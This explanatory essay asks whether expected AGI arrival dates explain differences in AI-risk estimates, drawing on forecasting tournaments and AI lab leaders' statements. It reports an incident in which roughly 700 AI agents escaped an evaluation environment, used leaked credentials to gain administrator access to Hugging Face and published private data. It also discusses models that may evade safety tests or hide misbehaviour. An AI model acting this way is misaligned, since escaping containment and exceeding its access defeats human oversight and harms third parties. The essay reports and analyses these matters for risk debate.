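# Short-timeline optimists and long-timeline pessimists: does the expected date of AGI explain how much risk people see?

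## What it means to say that timelines drive estimates of AI risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive and how anyone would recognise it, and they disagree even more about whether humanity would survive it. Some expect AGI, or a more capable successor, to kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from people, while others consider this close to impossible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who puts it at effectively zero.

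A popular explanation for this spread is that people expect AGI at different times. On this account, people who expect it within a few years see more danger than people who expect it late in the century or never, because they see little time to prepare. Two groups don't fit. The heads of several AI companies expect AGI soon and are fairly hopeful, as are accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and singularitarians, who look forward to AI transforming human life. The early thinkers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on making very capable AI safe, mostly thought AGI was decades away but were very worried about it. How much these groups count against the explanation depends on what it means for a date to "drive" a risk estimate, and people use that phrase for at least three different claims.

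### Timelines, deadlines and p(doom)

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the year in which AGI arrives. By convention, most people summarize it with the median, the year by which they give AGI a 50% chance of arriving. *AGI x-risk timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for using the year by which the chance is 10% instead, because the stakes are so high that preparations have to be ready by then. Two people with the same median can differ by decades on that earlier year.

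Timelines also depend on how AGI is defined. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-run questions. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance of existing by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour, or an economic transformation on that scale. When FRI asked about a single year in which world output exceeds every earlier year's by 15%, they gave a 3.75% chance of it happening by 2070.

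P(doom) is the informal name for a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe. "Catastrophe" usually means human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that experts use different meanings and that many give no time frame. The same paper lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, at 10–20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists him at about 50%. Both lists are second-hand, and readers can't tell whether Hinton changed his mind or answered two different questions.

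Comparing such numbers requires a deadline, the year by which the catastrophe would have happened. It also requires separating the chance that AGI arrives at all from the conditional risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if AGI does arrive.

### The formula

Let P(t) be the probability that AGI arrives in year t, and let c(t) be the conditional risk for that year, the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives then. The risk by a deadline D is

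R(D) = Σ P(t) × c(t), summed over every year t up to D.

The forecaster Eli Lifland published numbers for this in *Forecasting thread*, a 2022 online discussion. The last column is the product of his two figures.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Conditional risk | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
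| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |

The contributions add up to 50.45%, and Lifland noted that this matched his original guess of about 50%. If catastrophe follows soon after arrival, the same beliefs imply a p(doom) of about 5% by 2030, 21% by 2040 and 33% by 2060. A list of p(doom) figures without deadlines could include the overall 50% or any of these three figures.

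The formula leaves out catastrophes that AI weaker than AGI might cause, and it treats catastrophe as following soon after AGI arrives. If the damage is slow, c also depends on the deadline. For example, Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results of the 2022 tournament with FRI, gives the superforecasters' median for human extinction, assuming AGI arrives by 2070, as 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so two thirds of the risk they saw came after 2100. The AI experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%.

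If two people, Ana and Ben, disagree only about when AGI will arrive, their risk estimates can still differ. Both think AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe whenever it comes, but Ana gives it a 95% chance of arriving by 2100 and Ben gives it 50%. Ana's risk by 2100 is therefore 0.95 × 20% = 19%, and Ben's is 0.50 × 20% = 10%. Ana's estimate is 1.9 times Ben's, and this ratio would be the same if they agreed on 2% or 90% instead of 20%, because the shared figure cancels.

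The gap can be much larger with a deadline of 2036. If Ana gives AGI a 60% chance by then and Ben gives it 0.5%, her risk estimate is 12% and his is 0.1%, a 120-fold difference, though neither has changed their mind about what AGI would do. Dates alone can therefore produce a hundredfold disagreement about risk over ten years. They can do the same for risk by 2100 only if the person with later dates puts the chance of AGI this century at about 1% or less, which is a much stronger view than thinking it is a long way off.

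### Three claims that people run together

The arithmetic claim is that later arrival leaves less risk before a fixed deadline. If conditional risk stays the same, this follows from the formula, and no survey could refute it. But the claim doesn't apply to an estimate without a deadline, and it matters very little to one with a remote deadline. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, estimates the chance that AI destroys humanity over a few thousand years. It points out that familiar doubts about progress, such as a shortage of human-written training data, bear on the next few decades more than on millennia. Over thousands of years, it hardly matters whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2130. Later arrival also doesn't mean less risk by the deadline if conditional risk rises steeply enough the later AGI arrives. And if someone moved their median arrival date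 from 2035 to 2060 but left their estimate of risk by 2050 unchanged, that would be good evidence that the arithmetic played no part in their estimate.

The tournament medians fit the arithmetic claim. Hadshar reports that superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, while AI experts put it at 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%. The experts' estimate is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about 8 times for 2100. The gap should shrink like this if the groups differ partly in when they expect AGI, but it should also shrink if they differ over how long the damage takes, and the medians alone can't separate these explanations.

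The preparation claim concerns c(t) itself. It holds that AGI is less dangerous if it comes later, because people will have had longer to prepare. Mostly this means longer to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence (AI far better than the best people in nearly every field) built in 2022 would carry a 50% risk of existential catastrophe. He also guessed that each further year of alignment research would reduce the risk by about one percentage point, bringing it close to zero after fifty years. He called both figures very uncertain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), models when to launch a superintelligence. He assumes that the probability of catastrophe at launch declines as safety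 work advances, then works out how long a delay is worthwhile. In his model, both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, because a short wait is enough in the fast case and waiting reduces the risk little in the slow case. McAleese and Bostrom both gave reasons for assuming that risk declines with preparation, but neither measured the decline.

McAleese also gives several reasons why a later arrival could be more dangerous. The one that bears most directly on conditional risk is a hardware overhang, in which computing power has become so cheap that many small teams can build a dangerous system, including teams that can't afford safety staff. War between major powers could also destroy the cooperation that safety depends on. Delay leaves the world exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, but those count towards total existential risk, not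 the conditional risk of AGI. It would count against the preparation claim if a long stretch of well-funded alignment research left researchers no more able to control the newest systems than they were at the start, or if a late arrival put the technology into many careless hands. This claim is the hardest to check because nobody can observe c(t) directly.

The disagreement claim is that people who expect AGI earlier give higher risk estimates because of their dates. "Timeline-driven account" refers to this view, that differences in expected arrival explain much of the difference in risk estimates. It can be false even if the arithmetic and preparation claims are both true, because later dates might lower everyone's estimate a little while something else keeps the estimates far apart. The evidence against it would be people who share a date and still disagree widely about risk, or estimates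 that stay just as scattered once everyone assumes the same arrival date.

FRI has a little of both kinds of evidence. Different expected dates could in principle explain an eightfold gap in risk by 2100, given that the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 13%. But in a survey after the tournament, FRI asked forecasters to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070 and to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100 again. Hadshar reports that the estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered and from 2% to 6% among the experts. The experts' estimate went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, so most of the gap remained when both groups made the same assumption. However, only 23 experts answered, the wording on extinction had changed slightly, and "by 2070" still lets one person picture 2030 and another 2069.

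The starker case is a 2023 project in which FRI brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that after eight weeks of reading and argument, the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. Yet the concerned group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, so arrival by that milestone explains none of the gap. Dividing each group's risk estimate by its probability of reaching the milestone gives a rough conditional risk of 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics.

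A defender of the timeline-driven account could reasonably reply with another result from the same study. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, and counting a wider set of bad outcomes such as very low well-being or a halved population, the groups nearly agreed on the risk, at 40% and 30%. Dates do separate the groups, then, but for an event some way past AGI. The four-century gap between their medians comes from beliefs about how fast AI improves after it reaches human level and how well people keep control of it. Those beliefs belong to conditional risk, and counting them as part of the "timeline" would make the timeline-driven account true mostly by relabelling.

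### What sets conditional risk

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises of "doomers" and "boomers" into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The arrival date is one factual premise in a long chain. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's risk estimate for 2070 illustrates how much that premise contributes. According to Hadshar's summary, Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that building advanced, planning, strategically aware AI becomes feasible, and 80% that there are strong incentives to build and deploy it. He gave 40% that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do, and 65% that some deployed systems then seek power with very damaging results. The product is about 14%. Only the 65% for feasibility concerns the date. Raising it to 100% would increase the product to 21%, while raising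 the 40% to 100% would increase it to 34%.

Whether AI will have goals of its own is perhaps the deepest premise behind conditional risk. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control, and tends to agree that future systems will lack goals or drives and that people can simply switch off those that misbehave. The other sees AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expects drives towards self-preservation to emerge. For someone firmly in the tool camp, the conditional risk of a takeover is close to zero at any date. The argument for the agent view is that a capable system would seek resources and try to avoid being switched off, whatever its designers intended, because doing so helps achieve almost any goal.

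If AI does have goals, how much the date matters depends on how hard alignment is. In his thread answer, Lifland split his 50% chance of success by cause. He gave 10% to worlds where common-sense precautions are enough, 20% to worlds where hard technical work succeeds largely without help from governance, and 20% to worlds where it succeeds with strong help from governments and coordination. He thinks extra years do almost nothing for the easy worlds and help most where success depends mainly on technical work. People who think alignment is trivial or hopeless will therefore be fairly indifferent to dates, which matter most to people whose views fall in between.

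Takeoff speed, or how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, determines whether people get to correct their mistakes. Several teams in the 2022 tournament argued that a fast takeoff would leave only a few attempts at alignment and would make it hard for humans to stay in control. In a slow takeoff, accidents can be small and people can make repairs after them. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that repair is a permanent answer, because more powerful systems need more reliable safety mechanisms and there are limits to how reliable people can make them. Takeoff speed is different from the arrival date, though the two are easy to confuse. AGI could arrive next year and then improve slowly for decades, or arrive in 2090 and far surpass human level within a month.

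Estimates of risk also depend on whether governments might ban dangerous research or regulate it well, and whether companies might hold back or race. In the FRI project, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues note that three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public gave to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4, an explanation that does not involve the date of AGI.

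The definition of catastrophe can change an estimate as much as any of this. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish extinction, near-extinction, loss of autonomy (people can no longer make meaningful choices) and loss of political control, and they count the first three as failing to survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes gradual, permanent disempowerment without any single disaster. Rosenberg and colleagues required extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 0.38% chance that it would reduce the population below 5,000. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 46% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which is his probability that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful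 AI. He gave 22% for AI taking over and 20% for most people dying within those ten years, so a list that used either of these figures would make him look about half as worried.

### Moving the date by twenty years

We can test whether timelines drive a person's estimate of AI risk by moving their expected date for AGI by twenty years, holding their other premises fixed, and seeing how much the estimate changes. If it barely changes, the date was not driving it. The fixed premises include how much the person thinks an extra year of preparation is worth.

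If every arrival period in Lifland's table is pushed back twenty years and his own conditional risks for the new dates are applied, his total falls from 50% to about 47%. His risk by 2040 falls from 21% to zero, because the earliest arrival is now 2042. He wrote that "timelines matter a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount," which seems right for risk with no deadline and may even overstate their effect. With McAleese's slope, the same shift halves the estimate, from 40% for a superintelligence in 2032 to 20% for one in 2052. Whether dates matter to a person's long-run estimate depends heavily on how much they think each year of preparation reduces the risk.

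The result of this test can depend on whether people imagine believing in a later date or just suppose that AGI arrives later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected AGI much sooner than Lifland did, told him that his own risk estimate would be below 50% if he believed the later dates of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of transformative AI. Supposing that AGI arrives in 2042 reassured him less, because he then had to imagine, in part, a world where something odd had delayed it, such as a frightening accident, a fifteen-year ban, and then a rogue state building AGI on cheap hardware. A fairer test is to ask what people would think if they had always expected the later date for ordinary reasons, such as slower technical progress.

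Expecting AGI soon is also different from wanting it soon. Field asked respondents when humanity should build AGI, not when they expected it, and found that those with the tool view preferred earlier dates. Wanting AGI soon doesn't imply a low risk estimate either. Bostrom calculates that if people alive today would live another 1,400 years on average with successful superintelligence and another 40 without it, launching it immediately would raise their average life expectancy as long as the chance of annihilation is below about 97%.

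Expected date and estimated risk, taken together, sort people into four groups.

| | Low or moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI within about ten years** | Short-timeline optimist | Short-timeline pessimist |
| **AGI more than about twenty years away** | Long-timeline sceptic | Long-timeline pessimist |

The timeline-driven account fits the short-timeline pessimist and the long-timeline sceptic. The short-timeline optimist and the long-timeline pessimist are the awkward cases.

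The boundaries in this table are choices that affect how people are classified. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10–25%, which makes him a moderate if the border between moderate and high risk is 25% and a pessimist if it is 10%. One of the sceptics in the FRI project said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Sorting by the 10% year instead of the median would also move some people up a row. And because the rows count years from when a forecast is made, a forecast of 2045 was a long timeline in 2005 but falls into the gap between the rows in 2026.

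## Lab leaders who expect AGI within years and give moderate risk estimates

The best-known short-timeline optimists run the companies that build the most capable AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have all suggested that AI will match or surpass people fairly soon. Their views on risk are harder to determine, because Altman and Hassabis refuse to give a number and the figures attributed to Amodei and Musk are old or second-hand.

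### What each leader has said

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be two years away and would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything," Semafor reported. He calls such AI "a country of geniuses in a data center," and said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We are near the end of the exponential* that it was just a few years off. The two-year figure describes what is possible and isn't a median estimate.

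*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Amodei sees a 10–25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome." He gave that range in a 2023 podcast interview for the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, whether through the AI itself, people misusing it, or conflict it caused. That is broader than extinction or permanent loss of control, so his estimate for those alone may be lower.

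Altman's dates are vaguer. In a September 2024 essay he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which is about five and a half years if "a few" means two and nearly fourteen if it means five. When a reporter asked him on 30 July 2026 for the chance that AI wipes out humanity, he called the odds "very low" and declined to give even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

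In September several headlines tied Altman to a 10% risk estimate that wasn't his. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had just put the risk of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10% (Oreskovic, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026). When *Fortune* asked Altman about a risk of that size, he called a 10% chance of "killing everybody by the end of the decade" unacceptable (Bloomberg, *OpenAI's Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety*, 2026) and said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate (Prothom Alo, *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk "unacceptable"*, 2026).

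Hassabis gave the clearest forecast of the five in July 2025, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. He declined to give a p(doom) because a number would imply precision that nobody has, but he said the risk was above zero and probably not negligible. Musk said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI smarter than any individual person might arrive that year and would arrive no later than 2027. Scribner puts Musk's p(doom) at around 20%, while *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) puts it between 10% and 20%. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "in sight" but gave no year or probability.

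| | Expected arrival | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Amodei** | "Powerful AI" possible by about early 2028 (said January 2026) | 10–25% for a civilization-scale disaster, including misuse (said 2023) |
| **Altman** | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" (said September 2024) | "Very low" for extinction, with no number (said July 2026) |
| **Hassabis** | 50% chance of AGI by 2030 (said July 2025) | Above zero, with no number (said July 2025) |
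| **Musk** | AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2027 (said January 2026) | 10–20% or about 20%, outcome unspecified (reported September 2026) |
| **Zuckerberg** | Superintelligence "in sight" (said July 2025) | No figure |

None of these risk estimates has a deadline, but that matters less when the person expects AGI soon. If someone gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving by 2040 and puts the total risk by then at 20%, their estimate of the risk if AGI does arrive by then is about 21%. The two numbers are close because the person is almost certain that AGI will arrive by 2040. Amodei's 10–25% is therefore roughly how dangerous he thinks AGI would be, and the explanation for it has to come from his beliefs about what happens when AGI arrives.

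### Learning alignment from one model to the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of disaster from building AI depends heavily on what developers and governments do, and that good choices can make it "very small." He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster.

Someone can think that disaster is avoidable and still put the risk at 10–25%. To use invented numbers, suppose there is an 80% chance that people mostly choose well, which makes the risk 2%, and a 20% chance that they choose badly, which makes it 60%. The overall risk is then 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 60% = 13.6%, or about one in seven.

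Amodei thinks careful developers can work out alignment by experiment. They train a model, study how it misbehaves, change the training or the safeguards, and check whether the next model still misbehaves in the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to show the failures that matter. They couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models, by contrast, are a "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people don't.

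If this is right, the early arrival of AGI is less alarming than it sounds, because the models worth studying only appear a few years beforehand. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 would gain little from another thirty years of theorizing first.

The main objection is that lessons from weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones. Researchers can correct a model that can't fool them, but the same correction might teach a more capable model to hide its behaviour. Amodei accepts part of this. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he thinks that powerful models may evade assessments and that methods for seeing what happens inside a model are still limited. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that Altman told *Fortune* no lab has solved alignment, and that he gets nervous when he hears rumours that people think they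 have solved it well enough to keep training.

Amodei's answer is a system of checkpoints. Once a model reaches a certain level of capability, its developer would need evidence that it has specific safety properties before deploying it or moving on to a stronger one. This would help a lot if the tests work, but they would have to catch a model that is trying to pass them, and the objection is that they might not.

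### Finding faults while they are still small

The argument from gradual deployment applies the same reasoning outside the laboratory. If companies release a series of systems, each slightly more capable than the last, each system's faults show up while it is still too weak to do irreparable harm, and people fix them before the next system arrives. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* describes optimists who point to nuclear power, overpopulation and the Y2K bug, where people mostly averted the predicted disasters by adjusting as problems emerged. These optimists also say that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would make the most dangerous attacks easier to stop.

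An attack in July 2026 tested this argument. OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when a swarm of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OKdiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026) reports that the agents' model found 14 leaked credentials, gained administrator permissions and copied private data into a public dataset. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that about 700 agents took part.

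Supporters of gradual deployment can fairly cite this case in support of their view. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, and OpenAI changed its behaviour afterwards. OKdiario reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models for about two weeks in August and in September published six more cases of out-of-control agents. Altman called the attack OpenAI's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy.

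But Amodei drew a more worrying lesson from it. He thinks a swarm with the same aims and greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage, and that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also thinks progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. Gradual deployment depends on having enough time to find and fix what went wrong with one model before releasing the next, so it can fail if models come too quickly.

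The word "deployment" is also too narrow. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so a cautious release schedule would not have prevented the attack. Amodei's legislative proposals partly address this. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and regulators to be able to block internal use as well as public release. He also wants a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model may help build its successors.

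### A careful company in front

Amodei founded Anthropic on the theory that a company can lower the risk from the whole industry, including the models it doesn't build. He calls this a "Race to the Top." A careful company attracts good researchers and publishes its safety methods, which other companies adopt. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such conversations, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. The approach works better if the careful company is in the lead, though he thinks it still works to some extent if it isn't.

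Most of the evidence for this theory comes from Amodei's own recollections, but events in September 2026 offer some support. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. The theory predicts this response, although OpenAI had its own reasons to want outside scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack.

A careful company can stay ahead only by building powerful AI quickly, and Amodei acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field." A careful leader might persuade every company to adopt better safeguards, while competition with it brings dangerous models forward by a year. Amodei himself thinks a year of preparation at this stage is very valuable, so losing it could easily cancel out the better safeguards. He replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of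 its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. This claim is very hard to check because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

The other leaders don't all share this premise. TechRadar's *We can't get it back* reports that Altman fears both people losing control to AI and one person, company or country becoming far too powerful, so he prefers several competing AI efforts. Zuckerberg also treats a balance of power within the industry as essential to safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Someone worried mainly about concentrated power would not be reassured by a single company well ahead of the rest, however careful it was.

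### If others would build it anyway

Lab leaders also say that if they stopped, someone else would continue. Amodei thinks pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

This premise helps to justify building AI despite the risk, but it gives no reason to think the risk is moderate. If anything, it should raise the estimate, because it implies that nobody can stop the least careful developer. It supports a lower estimate only when combined with the claim about careful companies. If AGI is coming regardless, and careful developers make it safer, then the world is safer if they take part than if they abstain.

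Eli Lifland, the forecaster whose 2022 estimates appeared earlier, thinks lab leaders give up on cooperation too soon. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks development should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

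Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he worries about verifying compliance and would keep the export controls on advanced chips. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that, in the first reactions to his proposal, President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the idea as an attempt to hold back China's AI. But the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so a refusal in September doesn't settle what either government would accept later.

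### What an extra year or two would buy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that companies must improve AI more slowly. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wrote that gaining "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time for alignment.

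He put no number on "greatly," but he must think extra time reduces risk much more than some other writers think it does. At McAleese's rate of about one percentage point a year, two extra years would lower a 20% risk to 18%, which few people would call a great reduction.

If AGI arrived twenty years later than Amodei expects, the effect on his risk estimate would depend on when the delay occurred. If progress stalled at the level of today's models and resumed in the 2040s, researchers would have two decades to study systems that he considers highly informative, and by his reasoning the risk should fall substantially. If today's models had instead appeared twenty years later and then improved at the same speed, researchers would have the same few years to study them as they have now. His estimate should then hardly change, unless the extra decades produced better institutions or something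 else that helped.

Amodei therefore accepts the preparation claim for the period between the first models worth studying and the first critically dangerous ones. He cares a lot about how long that period lasts, but much less about the year in which it ends.

Lifland agrees with Amodei that a slowdown would lower the risk, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Even if AI speeds up safety research, he thinks people are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If both men expected AGI on the same date, they would still disagree about how hard alignment is.

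Lifland also modelled how much time Anthropic's proposals would gain. If the 60–90 day waiting period began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, he projects that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty.

Anthropic has taken smaller steps so far. It adopted a 14-day waiting period and postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Lifland projects that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. In his model, postponing the training run delays them by only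 two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is much harsher about the 14-day wait. He supposes that Anthropic's models will go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous levels of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, less than a quarter of the lower figure Amodei asked for.

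Amodei calls the waiting period a first small step, and he also wants regulators to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Strict thresholds could delay AGI by years. But Diario TI notes that he hasn't proposed values for them, so we can't yet tell whether his plan would produce the year or two that his argument depends on.

### How the other leaders responded

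Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development. He had already told *Fortune* that OpenAI couldn't advance capabilities much further without more progress on alignment and on understanding what its models are doing. Oreskovic reports that Altman also hinted at a pact between the leading companies. Two days after the essay appeared, Altman added that slowing down did not mean stopping.

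Musk's whole response was "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Musk nor Altman endorsed the full plan. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto.

Zuckerberg disagreed, writing on 15 September that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and can slow down without waiting for the others. In *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, Mathur (2026) reports Zuckerberg's argument that users won't want agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to do the same. Zuckerberg also said that labs could make AI safer by devoting most of their computing power to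 products for people, and that Meta had committed to this.

The delay to Muse suggests Zuckerberg agrees that time can make a model safer. He and Amodei disagree about whether companies will take enough time on their own. His incentives seem strong for faults that customers notice, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. They are weaker for faults that appear only inside a company, and the Hugging Face attack began in an internal evaluation that involved no customers. Liability is even weaker against a catastrophe that leaves no courts to enforce it.

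### Whether 10 to 25% counts as optimism

Altman calls a 10% chance of killing everyone unacceptable. Amodei's range starts at 10%, though it includes disasters that most people would survive. Even so, few people would call a one-in-ten chance of disaster optimistic. When Hubinger said "more than 10%" in September 2026, newspapers treated it as an alarm, although Amodei, who heads his company, had been giving a range that started at 10% since 2023.

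"Optimist" describes Amodei's hopes better than his risk estimate, which is moderate. His figures imply a 75–90% chance of avoiding disaster, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also believes people can reduce the risk. Someone could share all these beliefs and still consider the present risk intolerable. Altman calls the risk "very low", which is closer to ordinary optimism, but he also says he doesn't know how anyone could work out the odds, so his phrase expresses an attitude more than an estimate.

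The leaders' policy positions changed during 2026. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei was warning in an essay of a "real danger" of civilization-level damage. According to Semafor, he also argued in the essay that democracies must move carefully but fast enough to outpace autocracies. By September he was saying that they had to slow down. Altman said in late July that the industry might need to slow development to give society time to protect itself, and by September this was a main topic of OpenAI's internal discussions.

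Changes in their risk estimates are much harder to see. Altman has no number to revise, and press reports in September were still quoting Amodei's range from 2023. But Amodei became more worried about the pace of AI in the same year that he decided progress was speeding up, as the timeline-driven account would predict. He attributed his change of mind to both the faster progress and the Hugging Face attack. These came within a few months of each other, so we can't tell from his case how much of the extra worry came from having less time and how much from seeing what the agents did.

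## Whether commercial interest explains the lab leaders' estimates

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). A chief executive who thought AI was 90% likely to destroy humanity would have had trouble justifying that sale to investors or to himself. A moderate estimate from a chief executive in that position may therefore reflect his commercial interest more than the evidence.

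### Three ways an interest could lower an estimate

Motivated reasoning changes what a person sincerely believes. A founder who wants to keep building finds the reassuring arguments more convincing than he otherwise would. Selection changes who works at AI companies without changing anyone's beliefs. People who think the risk is very high decline to found or join these companies, or they leave, so the people who remain were less worried to begin with. Strategic speech means saying something other than what one believes, perhaps because a frightening number would upset customers or regulators.

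These mechanisms predict different things about the people in and around the companies.

| | Motivated reasoning | Selection | Strategic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Founders** | Sincere estimates fall as their stake grows | Estimates were moderate before they founded the company | Private estimates are higher than public ones |
| **Staff** | People with more shares worry less | Staff worry less than similar researchers who turned the job down | Staff sound more worried in private |
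| **Leavers** | Worry grows after they leave and sell their shares | Worry came first and made them leave | They reveal on leaving what they already believed |
| **Safety teams** | They overrate their own methods | They think their work can reduce the risk | They are franker with colleagues than with the public |

All three can also push estimates up. A company might exaggerate the danger of its product to make it sound powerful, and one with a reputation for caution may attract unusually worried recruits.

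### What psychology and drug trials suggest

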